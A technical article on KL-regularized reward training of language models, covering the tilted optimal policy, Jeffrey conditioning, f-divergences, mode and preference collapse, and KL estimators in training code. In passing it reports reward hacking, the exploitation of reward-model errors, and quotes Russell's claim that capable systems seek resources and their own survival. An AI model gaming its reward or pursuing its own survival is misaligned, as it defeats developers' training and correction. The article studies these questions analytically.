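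These penalties are proportional to β. The optimum keeps formality at exactly 30 percent for every positive β, but when β is small, policies with a very different tone can score almost as well. Suppose a run ends with the optimal accuracy but a score 0.01 below the best possible. Its formality could be as high as 39 percent at β = 0.5 and as high as 96 percent at β = 0.01.

### Jeffrey conditioning

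The theory of belief revision uses the same mathematics under the name *Jeffrey conditioning*. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced it in his 1957 doctoral thesis and later discussed it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Bayes' rule applies when someone learns for certain that an event has happened. Jeffrey thought that observation rarely makes anyone certain of a proposition, so he wanted a rule for evidence that only shifts probabilities.

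Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, give the example of a radio listener who knows that either Olivier or Gielgud is about to read Shakespeare. After hearing the voice, the listener thinks it is probably Olivier. The listener could hardly list the vocal features that led to this judgment, so there is no obvious event to use in Bayes' rule.

Jeffrey's rule starts from a partition, a set of cells E₁, E₂, … exactly one of which is true. The evidence gives each cell a new probability P*(Eᵢ), and the probability of any other event A becomes

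$$P^*(A) = \sum_i P(A \mid E_i)\, P^*(E_i)$$

The relative probabilities within each cell do not change. In another of Diaconis and Zabell's examples, four defendants, two of them left-handed, are equally likely to be the thief. Evidence then raises the probability that the thief is left-handed to 80 percent. Each left-handed defendant goes from 25 percent to 40 percent, and each of the other two falls to 10 percent. Defendants who use the same hand remain equally likely because the evidence does not distinguish between them.

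The idea is older than Jeffrey. Diaconis and Zabell quote a problem from Whitworth's textbook *Choice and Chance* (1901 edition) about a race between A, B and C. News in favour of A reduces the chance that A loses to 11/18 of its earlier value. Whitworth concludes that B's and C's chances of winning each fall by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Reward training can be read as Jeffrey conditioning if each cell contains all the outputs with the same reward. The reference model supplies the old probabilities, and Jeffrey's rule gives the optimal policy when the new probability of each cell a is π_ref(a)exp(r(a)/β)/Z. Conversely, a Jeffrey update that leaves every cell with some probability is the optimal policy when each cell's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This follows from *Maximum Entropy* (2009), which derives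 Jeffrey's rule by multiplying the old probabilities by an exponential factor and finds that this factor must be proportional to the same ratio.

Diaconis and Zabell show that the coarsest partition on which Jeffrey's rule can turn one given distribution into another groups together all outcomes whose probabilities change by the same factor. For the tilted distribution, these groups are exactly the outputs with equal reward. The reward is therefore a *sufficient statistic* for distinguishing the optimal policy from the reference model. Once an output's reward is known, its text gives no further evidence about which of the two produced it.

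The other theorem concerns two partitions, such as correct versus wrong and formal versus informal. Every Jeffrey update on one partition leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged if and only if the two are independent. So a trait's overall frequency stays the same under any change in accuracy only when the trait is independent of correctness.

The conditional probabilities stay fixed for different reasons in training and in belief revision. For Diaconis and Zabell, a person revising beliefs must judge whether the evidence bears on the probabilities within each cell, a question on which "Mathematics has nothing to offer". The alternative, which they call *mechanical updating*, is to choose the distribution closest to the old one among those with the new cell probabilities. If KL divergence is the measure of closeness, the result is Jeffrey's rule, by essentially the same argument as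 the chain-rule proof.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Caticha and Giffin (2006) argue that people should revise only the beliefs that new evidence requires them to correct, and they derive both Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule by minimizing KL divergence. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) objects that the agreement between KL minimization and Jeffrey's rule is "simply a fluke". It argues that when evidence sets only lower bounds on probabilities, the natural extension of Jeffrey's rule, which it takes to be correct, need not minimize KL divergence.

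This dispute doesn't affect the theorem about training, because the developer has put the KL divergence into the objective. But it does affect how we should interpret the result. A person who follows Jeffrey's rule keeps a conditional probability because they have judged the evidence irrelevant to it. The optimal policy can keep a trait's conditional frequency even if nobody has considered whether that frequency is desirable, because changing it would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

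### Other penalties

KL divergence is one of a family of measures called *f-divergences*. Each of them averages a convex function f of the probability ratio over the reference distribution:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

The KL penalty has f(t) = t log t. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the optimum for a general f, provided that every output has some reference probability and f meets certain conditions:

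$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; (f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here (f')⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative of f, and the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor that multiplies the reference probability depends only on the reward. Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their ratios, neutral traits keep their conditional frequencies, and traits independent of the reward keep their overall frequencies, just as with KL. Diaconis and Zabell had already proved the corresponding result for belief revision. For any strictly convex f, Jeffrey's rule gives the unique closest distribution with given cell probabilities.

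Wu and colleagues' conditions allow KL divergence in either direction but exclude the chi-squared divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)². *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) extends the formula to that case, where the factor is 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), or zero if that is negative. The optimal policy can therefore give low-reward outputs zero probability, which never happens with the KL penalty. In the example with 40 percent accuracy, all wrong answers disappear once β falls to 0.2, but 30 percent of the correct ones are still formal.

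The property fails for the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, because its f is not strictly convex. At β = 0.5, every optimal policy in the example is always correct, so 60 percentage points of probability must move from wrong answers to correct ones. The distance is the same whichever correct answers receive that probability, so formality can be anywhere from 12 to 72 percent among policies with the same score.

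The forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's samples, preserves probability ratios only among outputs that the reference model can produce. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy can also give probability to outputs with zero reference probability if their reward is high enough. If several of these outputs tie for the highest reward, the objective doesn't determine how the policy divides that probability among them.

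### Independent features with separate rewards

What distinguishes the KL penalty is its effect when the reward is a sum. Suppose a and b are independent under the reference model and the reward is r₁(a) + r₂(b). The exponential of a sum is a product, so the optimum splits into two separate tilts:

$$\pi^*(a,b) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{r_1(a)/\beta}}{Z_1} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\, e^{r_2(b)/\beta}}{Z_2}$$

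Each feature changes as if the other had no reward, and the two remain independent. Other penalties generally lack this property. Keep the reward of 1 for a correct answer, add a bonus of 1 for a formal one, and leave β at 0.5:

| Penalty | Accuracy without the bonus | Accuracy with the bonus | Formal among correct, with the bonus | Formal among wrong, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 83% | 83% | 76% | 76% |
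| Forward KL | 76% | 82% | 84% | 45% |
| Chi-squared | 64% | 64% | 43% | 65% |

With the KL penalty, the bonus changes only the tone. With forward KL, it also raises accuracy and makes correct answers more formal than wrong ones. With chi-squared, accuracy stays the same, but wrong answers become more formal than correct ones. Tone and correctness were independent in the reference model, and the reward for each did not depend on the other, so the choice of penalty causes these correlations.

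For the features to change separately, the factor for a sum of two rewards must equal the product of the factors for each, up to a constant factor. Among continuous positive functions, only exponentials have this property. The derivative of f must then be logarithmic, which gives t log t and therefore the KL divergence.

Caticha and Giffin regard this as a reason to use KL divergence for all belief revision. An earlier version of their theory required that two systems believed to be independent stay independent after separate evidence about each, which was enough to single out the logarithmic form. Critics of a weaker consistency requirement had argued that it allows a whole family of divergences. Caticha and Giffin adopt such a requirement, find that it does allow a family when the two systems are identical, and then argue that a single member must apply everywhere. They identify that member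 as KL divergence by appealing to the empirical success of statistical mechanics.

Diaconis and Zabell took two independent yes-or-no traits, each with a probability of one half, and looked for the closest distribution in which each trait has a probability of two thirds. Minimizing KL divergence gives both traits together a probability of 4/9, which keeps them independent. Minimizing total variation instead gives 5/12, making them dependent. Because the answer depends on the measure of closeness, they distrusted claims that minimizing KL divergence is the only correct way to revise probabilities.

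A developer may have good reasons to train with a penalty other than KL. Wu and colleagues cite work in which a mixture of KL and chi-squared divergence limited the exploitation of errors in the reward model better than KL alone. The mixture still preserves the conditional frequencies of neutral traits, but with this penalty a reward for one feature can affect how often another occurs, even if the two are independent in the reference model.

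## How correlated traits and small reward differences change the result

In a real reference model, few traits are independent of the reward. For instance, a model that learned much of its mathematics from textbooks may be right more often when it writes formally. Training it to answer correctly would then also make it more formal.

The previous section gave the factor by which training changes the frequency of a trait b. In symbols,

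$$\pi^*(b) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid b\big]}{Z}$$

A trait becomes more common if the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs with that trait is higher than Z, the average over all of its outputs.

### When correct answers are more often formal

This example uses the same math problem, with 40 percent accuracy, β = 0.5 and 30 percent of all answers formal. This time, 60 percent of the correct answers are formal, but only 10 percent of the wrong ones are.

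| Type of answer | Reference model | Weight after the tilt | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formal | 24% | 1.773 | 49.9% |
| Correct, informal | 16% | 1.182 | 33.2% |
| Wrong, formal | 6% | 0.060 | 1.7% |
| Wrong, informal | 54% | 0.540 | 15.2% |

Formal answers now make up about 52 percent of the total, which matches the formula. In the reference model, 80 percent of formal answers are correct, so exp(r/β) averages 0.8 × 7.39 + 0.2 ≈ 6.11 among them. Dividing by Z ≈ 3.56 gives a factor of 1.72, which raises the share of formal answers from 30 to 52 percent.

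The share of formal answers can never exceed 60 percent, however small β is. Correct answers are still formal 60 percent of the time and wrong ones 10 percent, so at an accuracy of p the overall share is 0.1 + 0.5p. More generally, if the reward has a highest value, the frequency of any trait approaches its reference frequency among the highest-reward outputs as β approaches zero. That limit is 100 percent if all of those outputs have the trait and zero if none do.

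If a model has become more formal, a developer can look for evidence that the reward favours formality directly by measuring how often correct answers to a single prompt are formal. If the reward depends only on correctness, this frequency stays at its reference value at the optimum, whereas a bonus for formality would raise it. The overall frequency of formal answers rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

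### The covariance formula

To see how fast a trait moves, let λ = 1/β be the weight on the reward, and write the optimal policy for each λ as π_λ. Differentiating the logarithm of the tilted distribution gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda} \log \pi_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]$$

Outputs with an above-average reward gain probability, and the rest lose it. Now let b(y) be any number that describes an output, such as its word count, or 1 for formal and 0 for informal. Multiplying by b(y)π_λ(y) and summing over outputs gives

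$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_\lambda[b] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[b\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[b]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(b, r)$$

As 1/β increases, the average of the trait b changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the reward. If b is the reward itself, this covariance is the reward's variance, so the average reward never falls as the penalty weakens. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) points out that the optimal policies for different amounts of KL divergence form an exponential family, a standard class of distributions. The covariance formula holds for such families in general.

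The covariance is the one under the current optimum, which changes with β. In the math example it starts at 0.12:

| β | Accuracy | Formality | Covariance | Formality if the covariance stayed at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 32% | 0.124 | 32% |
| 1 | 64% | 42% | 0.115 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 52% | 0.070 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 59.5% | 0.005 | 90% |

Extrapolating from the reference model works well down to about β = 1. At smaller β, wrong answers become rare, so the reward hardly varies and its covariance with formality shrinks towards zero. Formality therefore levels off just below 60 percent.

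A trait can become more or less frequent even if it has zero covariance with the reward in the reference model. Suppose answers earn 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often, and the model apologizes only in the answers that earn 0.5. Apologies then have zero covariance with the reward, because the answers that contain them earn exactly the average. But their frequency falls from 33 percent to 24 percent at β = 0.5 and to 0.7 percent at β = 0.1, as probability moves to the answers that earn 1. Only independence, the stronger condition in the previous section, keeps the frequency fixed at every β.

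### Rewards with no highest value

Formality levels off because no answer can earn more than 1. The result is different if the trait and the reward follow a joint Gaussian distribution in the reference model. Multiplying a Gaussian by exp(r/β) moves its centre but leaves its variances and covariances unchanged. If c is the covariance of trait and reward and σ² is the variance of the reward, then

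$$\mathbb{E}^*[b] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[b] + \frac{c}{\beta}, \qquad \mathbb{E}^*[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r] + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

The covariance never shrinks, so the average of the trait moves without bound as β approaches zero.

Length is one example, since people comparing two answers often prefer the more detailed one. Suppose the reference model's answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the reward has a variance of 1, and the correlation between length and reward is 0.3. The covariance is then 30. The optimal policy's answers average 330 words at β = 1, 360 words at β = 0.5 and 600 words at β = 0.1.

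The last figure is doubtful. At β = 0.1 the average reward is ten standard deviations above the reference average, where no one could check that the Gaussian still fits, and a real system would cap the length anyway. The Gaussian case does show that a trait can keep changing for as long as higher rewards remain available. Even then, the average length at any particular reward is the same as in the reference model. The policy's answers are long because they now earn rewards that the reference model almost never earned, and long answers were already typical at those rewards.

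The KL divergence in this example is σ²/(2β²), so the average reward rises by σ times the square root of twice the divergence. Bai and colleagues observed a similar square-root relation. They measured it during training, however, whereas the formula compares optimal policies at different values of β. The trait also changes in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so at 10 nats the answers in the example would be about 134 words longer than the reference model's.

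### Russell's claim about unconstrained variables

These two examples are a useful test of a well-known argument about the dangers of optimization. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Earlier in the piece, Russell says that human values are hard to specify and that a sufficiently capable system will seek resources and its own survival to complete its task. AI Impacts, a research group, reproduces the passage at greater length.

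With a KL penalty, Russell's condition doesn't strictly hold, because the divergence depends on every feature of the output. Without the penalty, the condition does hold, but ignoring a variable is not enough to send it to an extreme. If changing the variable doesn't affect the reward, all its values are equally good. It goes to an extreme when changing it helps to earn more reward. A delivery service that pays its drivers only for speed should expect them to use a lot of fuel, because using more fuel lets them drive faster.

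According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Russell's claim is likely true when a system maximizes a variable and so pushes it to values that would not occur naturally, but doubtful when the variables need only take plausible values. The math problem fits the second case. The reference model already answers it correctly 40 percent of the time, so a correct answer is a plausible output, and formality stops at 60 percent. The Gaussian example fits the first case, because an average reward ten standard deviations above normal is not plausible, and length grows along with it.

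*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects to Russell on other grounds, arguing that a system is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly. In the math example, the KL penalty alone keeps formality from going further, even though the formula assumes that the reward is known exactly.

So Russell's claim can hold even with a KL penalty if β is small, the trait is correlated with the reward, and the highest-reward outputs have an extreme value of the trait. The last condition will seldom hold when the reward is a binary check on an answer the model already gives fairly often. It is more likely to hold with a learned reward model, whose scores have no obvious ceiling.

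### How small differences in reward become large

A reward model also gives almost every output its own score, so outputs with a trait that developers consider neutral may score slightly higher or lower than outputs without it. In the version of the math problem where 30 percent of answers are formal whether or not they are correct, an extra reward of 0.01 for formal answers multiplies the odds of formality by exp(0.01/β). The share of formal answers rises to 30.4 percent at β = 0.5, 32 percent at β = 0.1, 54 percent at β = 0.01 and 99.99 percent at β = 0.001.

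GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) describe 0.001 as a common KL penalty coefficient. At that value, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and one earns 0.1 more reward, the optimal policy produces that one more than 10⁴³ times as often. They note that replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness has the same effect, because the probability ratio still depends exponentially on the reward gap. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same ratio to explain reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward. If the learned reward ranks two equally likely images in the wrong order, the optimal policy favours the worse image by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap.

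Outputs that differ in both reward and reference probability become equally likely when

$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one good output had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. By the equation, the trained policy should produce the two equally often at β ≈ 0.13. Above that value the lower-reward output is more likely, and below it the higher-reward output is. The simulated policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. When β is far below 0.13, the lower-reward output practically disappears.

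*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula and reaches an apparently opposite result. It proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every output with nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. The proof is correct, but it counts only a probability of exactly zero as collapse, and an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice either.

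GX-Chen and colleagues also apply the term "mode collapse" to exact ties in reward, where the optimum keeps the reference model's ratios. Keeping those ratios is a real limitation for anyone hoping that training will make rare solutions more common. But the correct answers are no less varied than they were before training, so the paper's title, which describes KL-regularized training as "designed to mode collapse", fits ties less well than unequal rewards.

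### Preference collapse

Small differences in reward can come from honest disagreement among people. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine that 51 percent of raters prefer one response and 49 percent prefer another. A perfectly accurate reward model of the usual kind would give the more popular response a reward higher by log(51/49), or about 0.04. Maximizing reward alone would then make the language model give the majority's answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*.

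With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on β and the reference model. If the reference model gives the two responses equally often, the optimal policy gives the majority's response 51 percent of the time at β = 1, 60 percent at β = 0.1 and 98 percent at β = 0.01. If the reference model favours the minority's response by four to one, the optimal policy gives the majority's response only 21 percent of the time at β = 1. The error at that setting comes from the reference model, whose probabilities were not fitted to the raters' opinions. Xiao and colleagues stress that a perfect reward model would not remove this bias, and show that switching to another f-divergence would not either.

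To correct this, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the negative logarithm of the policy's own probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the 51 to 49 split. The reference model no longer appears in the formula, so nothing rules out gibberish, a problem Ziegler and colleagues had found with their own bonus for randomness. Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. The KL divergence they measured between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This comparison favours their method because they designed it to reduce that divergence.

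Whether a model should match the split in its raters' preferences depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues point out that a restaurant chain choosing a new dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But if 51 percent of raters recognize the correct answer to a factual question, few users would want the model to give the wrong one 49 percent of the time.

### Raters who prefer typical text

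A reward can also depend on the reference model itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and that their ratings therefore favour text that a language model finds likely. They call this *typicality bias* and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

leaving out a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Here r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the tilted distribution gives

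$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If α is positive, the optimum raises the reference probabilities to a power above one. Responses of equal quality no longer keep their probability ratios. If one was twice as likely as another, it becomes more than twice as likely. The theorem about ties still holds, but it has no ties to apply to because the reward now depends on every detail of the wording.

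The effect on a trait depends on how many ways there are to express it. Suppose 30 percent of a model's solutions open with a friendly remark, in 30 wordings that each have a probability of 1 percent. The other 70 percent open with one of 7 stock phrases, each with a probability of 10 percent. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the friendly openings get a total weight of 30 × 0.01² = 0.003 before rescaling, and the stock phrases get 7 × 0.1² = 0.07. The share of friendly solutions therefore falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent. This can happen even if the raters didn't dislike friendliness, because each friendly wording was less typical than each stock phrase.

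To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the more likely response in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using likelihoods from one large base model and 0.65 using likelihoods from another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

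These numbers need rescaling before they go into the formula, because the estimates used log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, the second is 100 times the first, so an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. The power is then 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 6.7 at β = 0.001. A reward for the probability of the whole response would also favour short answers, contrary to the usual preference for detail, because each additional token lowers that probability. The direction of the bias in HelpSteer seems clear, but how much collapse it causes depends heavily on β and response length.

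Zhang and colleagues also followed the Tülu 3 model family through training, asking each version for poems and scoring how much the poems differed from one another in meaning. The score fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 percent after instruction tuning and 10.8 percent after direct preference optimization. Roughly 70 percent of the total loss therefore came before the model had trained on any preferences. Typicality bias in the preference data could explain the second drop but not the first. Supervised training does not always cause such a loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models produce outputs more varied than the target text, and that further supervised training moved diversity towards the target's level, whether it had started above or below.

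Changing the prompt recovered much of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with their probabilities, instead of just one response. In creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. After preference training, the Tülu model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity with this prompt and 24 percent with an ordinary one. Asking for the probabilities may matter less than asking for a list. On a four-point scale, people rated the diversity of jokes requested one at a time at 1.83, jokes from a plain list at 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities at 3.01. The probabilities helped more for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

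### Changing the target to keep more variety

Developers who want a different optimum can change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which uses the equation for equally likely outputs. They choose a threshold for a good reward and, among the outputs that reach it, take the likeliest under the reference model as an anchor z. Every other good output y then gets the reward

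$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while rewards below the threshold stay as they were. The rarer a good output is, the larger its bonus, and the bonus exactly cancels its disadvantage in the reference model. In Dymetman's toy example, the three correct outputs have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. At β = 0.5, their rewards become 1.39, 1 and 1.10, and the optimal policy produces each about 30 percent of the time.

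The property proved in the previous section therefore no longer holds under MARA. Among good outputs, a neutral trait's frequency is now the fraction of distinct good outputs that have it, whatever its reference frequency was. This makes sense when there are only a few possible answers, but it would make less sense for essays. There are far more ways to write a correct long answer than a correct short one, so a uniform distribution over all of them would consist almost entirely of long and unusual texts. In practice, the algorithm picks its anchor from a batch of sampled outputs, so it can only adjust rewards for texts the model already produces.

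GX-Chen and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using real users' requests and a learned reward model. They compared it with GRPO and RLOO, two common training algorithms, and scored the results with a second reward model that had played no part in training:

| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
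| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward-KL version did best on the first two measures. The reverse-KL version's lead over RLOO in distinct answers could be due to chance, because the standard error is about 0.25. Every trained model's answers also became somewhat less diverse in meaning. In drug discovery, a model trained with MARA to propose molecules produced 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, and 5,635 compared with 5,433 on another. These gains are small, and broader measures of structural variety were about the same.

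Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, change the target in another way, by rewarding the model if at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They show that the optimum is still a tilted distribution, but that each prompt has its own effective penalty strength

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1 - p^*)^{k-1}}$$

where p* is the optimal policy's success rate on a single attempt. The penalty is stronger on prompts the model already solves and weaker on hard ones. For k = 4 and β = 0.5, a reference success rate of 40 percent rises to only 56 percent, compared with 83 percent for the ordinary objective, while a rate of 1 percent rises to 24 percent, compared with 7. Correct answers to the same prompt still keep their reference ratios. This objective preserves variety by leaving more of the reference distribution in place on easy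 problems.

In their simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was right. In the tilted distribution, which is the optimum, the two answers would have kept their reference ratio. But with the ordinary penalty, at several values of β, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which was more likely at the start, and the others settled on 2. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often. The course of training seems to have caused the ordinary runs to collapse, as in Sinha and colleagues' analysis of tied rewards.

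A similar gap between objective and training may explain the results in *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026). Li and colleagues regard the type of divergence as an important and neglected cause of lost diversity. They replaced the reverse KL penalty with f-divergences estimated from the initial model's own samples, which improved both the single-attempt success rate and the chance of at least one success in several attempts on math and database-query problems. But at the optimum, all the common smooth f-divergences keep correct answers with equal rewards in the same ratios as in the reference model. If the correct answers became more varied relative to one another, the likely reason is that the new penalty kept training closer to its optimum.

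Dymetman suggests another cause, which applies when the network cannot represent the tilted distribution. Suppose it can represent two policies. One is correct 98 percent of the time, gives varied correct answers and has a KL divergence of 0.9 nats from the reference model. The other repeats one safe answer, is correct 99.9 percent of the time and has a divergence of 4 nats. The repetitive policy scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.006, because its extra 1.9 percentage points of accuracy then outweigh the penalty for its extra 3.1 nats of divergence. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction. If it is right, reducing β can make a network less varied even when all correct answers earn the same reward.

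## How training algorithms implement the penalty

The tilted distribution is the optimum when training maximizes the average reward minus an exact KL penalty. Training code has to estimate the penalty from samples, and some widely used code follows the gradient of a different penalty, which changes the optimum.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible output, and there are far too many. But the divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs. The training algorithm already samples those to compute rewards, so it can estimate the divergence from the same samples.

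Three estimators are common, and most papers use the names that John Schulman gave them in a 2020 blog post. Let δ be a sampled output's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

$$k_1 = -\log \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log \delta$$

The first, k1, is the log-ratio whose average defines the KL divergence, so it is correct on average, but its individual values vary a lot and can be negative. k3 adds the term δ − 1, which averages zero over the policy's samples, so k3 is also correct on average, and it is never negative. The average of k2 is close to the divergence only when the two distributions are similar.

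The usual argument for k3 is that it is less noisy than k1. In the greeting example, the reference model says "Hello" half the time. If the policy says it 55 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.005 nats. A single k1 value then has a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times the divergence, compared with 0.0007 for a single k3 value. But if the policy says "Hello" 90 percent of the time, k3 is no less noisy, with standard deviations of 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point out that k3's variance can be infinite when the distributions differ enough.

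### Why a good estimate can give a bad gradient

Training doesn't use the value of the penalty directly. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights. A change in the weights affects the average of an estimator k in two ways, because it alters the value of k for each output and also how often the policy produces that output:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

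Some programs add the estimator to the *loss*, the quantity that the software differentiates. The samples are already fixed at that point, so this computes only the first term of the gradient. Other programs subtract the estimator from the reward and treat it as a constant, which computes only the second term.

For k1, the first term is zero. The reference model doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so the gradient of k1 is just the gradient of log π(y), and

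$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

On average, k1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty, whatever the value of β, and only adds noise. The second term must then be the whole gradient, so using k1 in the reward is correct.

With k3, both placements give the wrong gradient. Take the policy that says "Hello" 90 percent of the time and measure gradients with respect to the log-odds of "Hello". A positive number means that the penalty moves the policy back towards the reference model:

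| Penalty | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.20 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.20 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 |

k3 has the wrong sign when used in the reward, because it grows as the policy's probability for an output moves away from the reference model's in either direction. "Hi" has fallen from 50 percent under the reference model to 10 percent under the policy, so it receives a penalty of 2.39, compared with 0.14 for "Hello". Training then makes "Hi" even rarer, which moves the policy further from the reference model.

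In the loss, k3 does pull the policy back toward the reference model, but its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's samples. Liu and colleagues compare the weight each sampled output gets in the gradient, which is −log δ for the exact penalty and 1 − δ for k3 in the loss. The two weights are nearly equal when δ is close to 1. For an output 100 times likelier under the policy than under the reference model, they are 4.6 and 0.99. For one 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99. The k3 loss therefore only weakly discourages outputs that the policy overproduces, and it depends on rare samples of outputs that the policy has nearly dropped. If the policy outputs "Hello" 99.9 percent of the time and "Hi" otherwise, almost all of the average pull comes from the "Hi" samples, which most batches will not contain.

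### What happened in training runs

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt.

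| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased, forward KL for each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at β = 1. Liu and colleagues also put k1 in the loss when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at β = 0.5, and the run was almost indistinguishable from one with no penalty. Both outcomes are consistent with a gradient that is pure noise, since noise can destabilize one run without harming another.

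Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, on further MATH-style problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy with k1 in the reward was about 6 percent higher in relative terms on the mathematics and 19 percent higher on the sciences. Llama's gains were 16 percent on the mathematics and 4 percent on the sciences. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the full gradient, also beat k3 in the loss alone.

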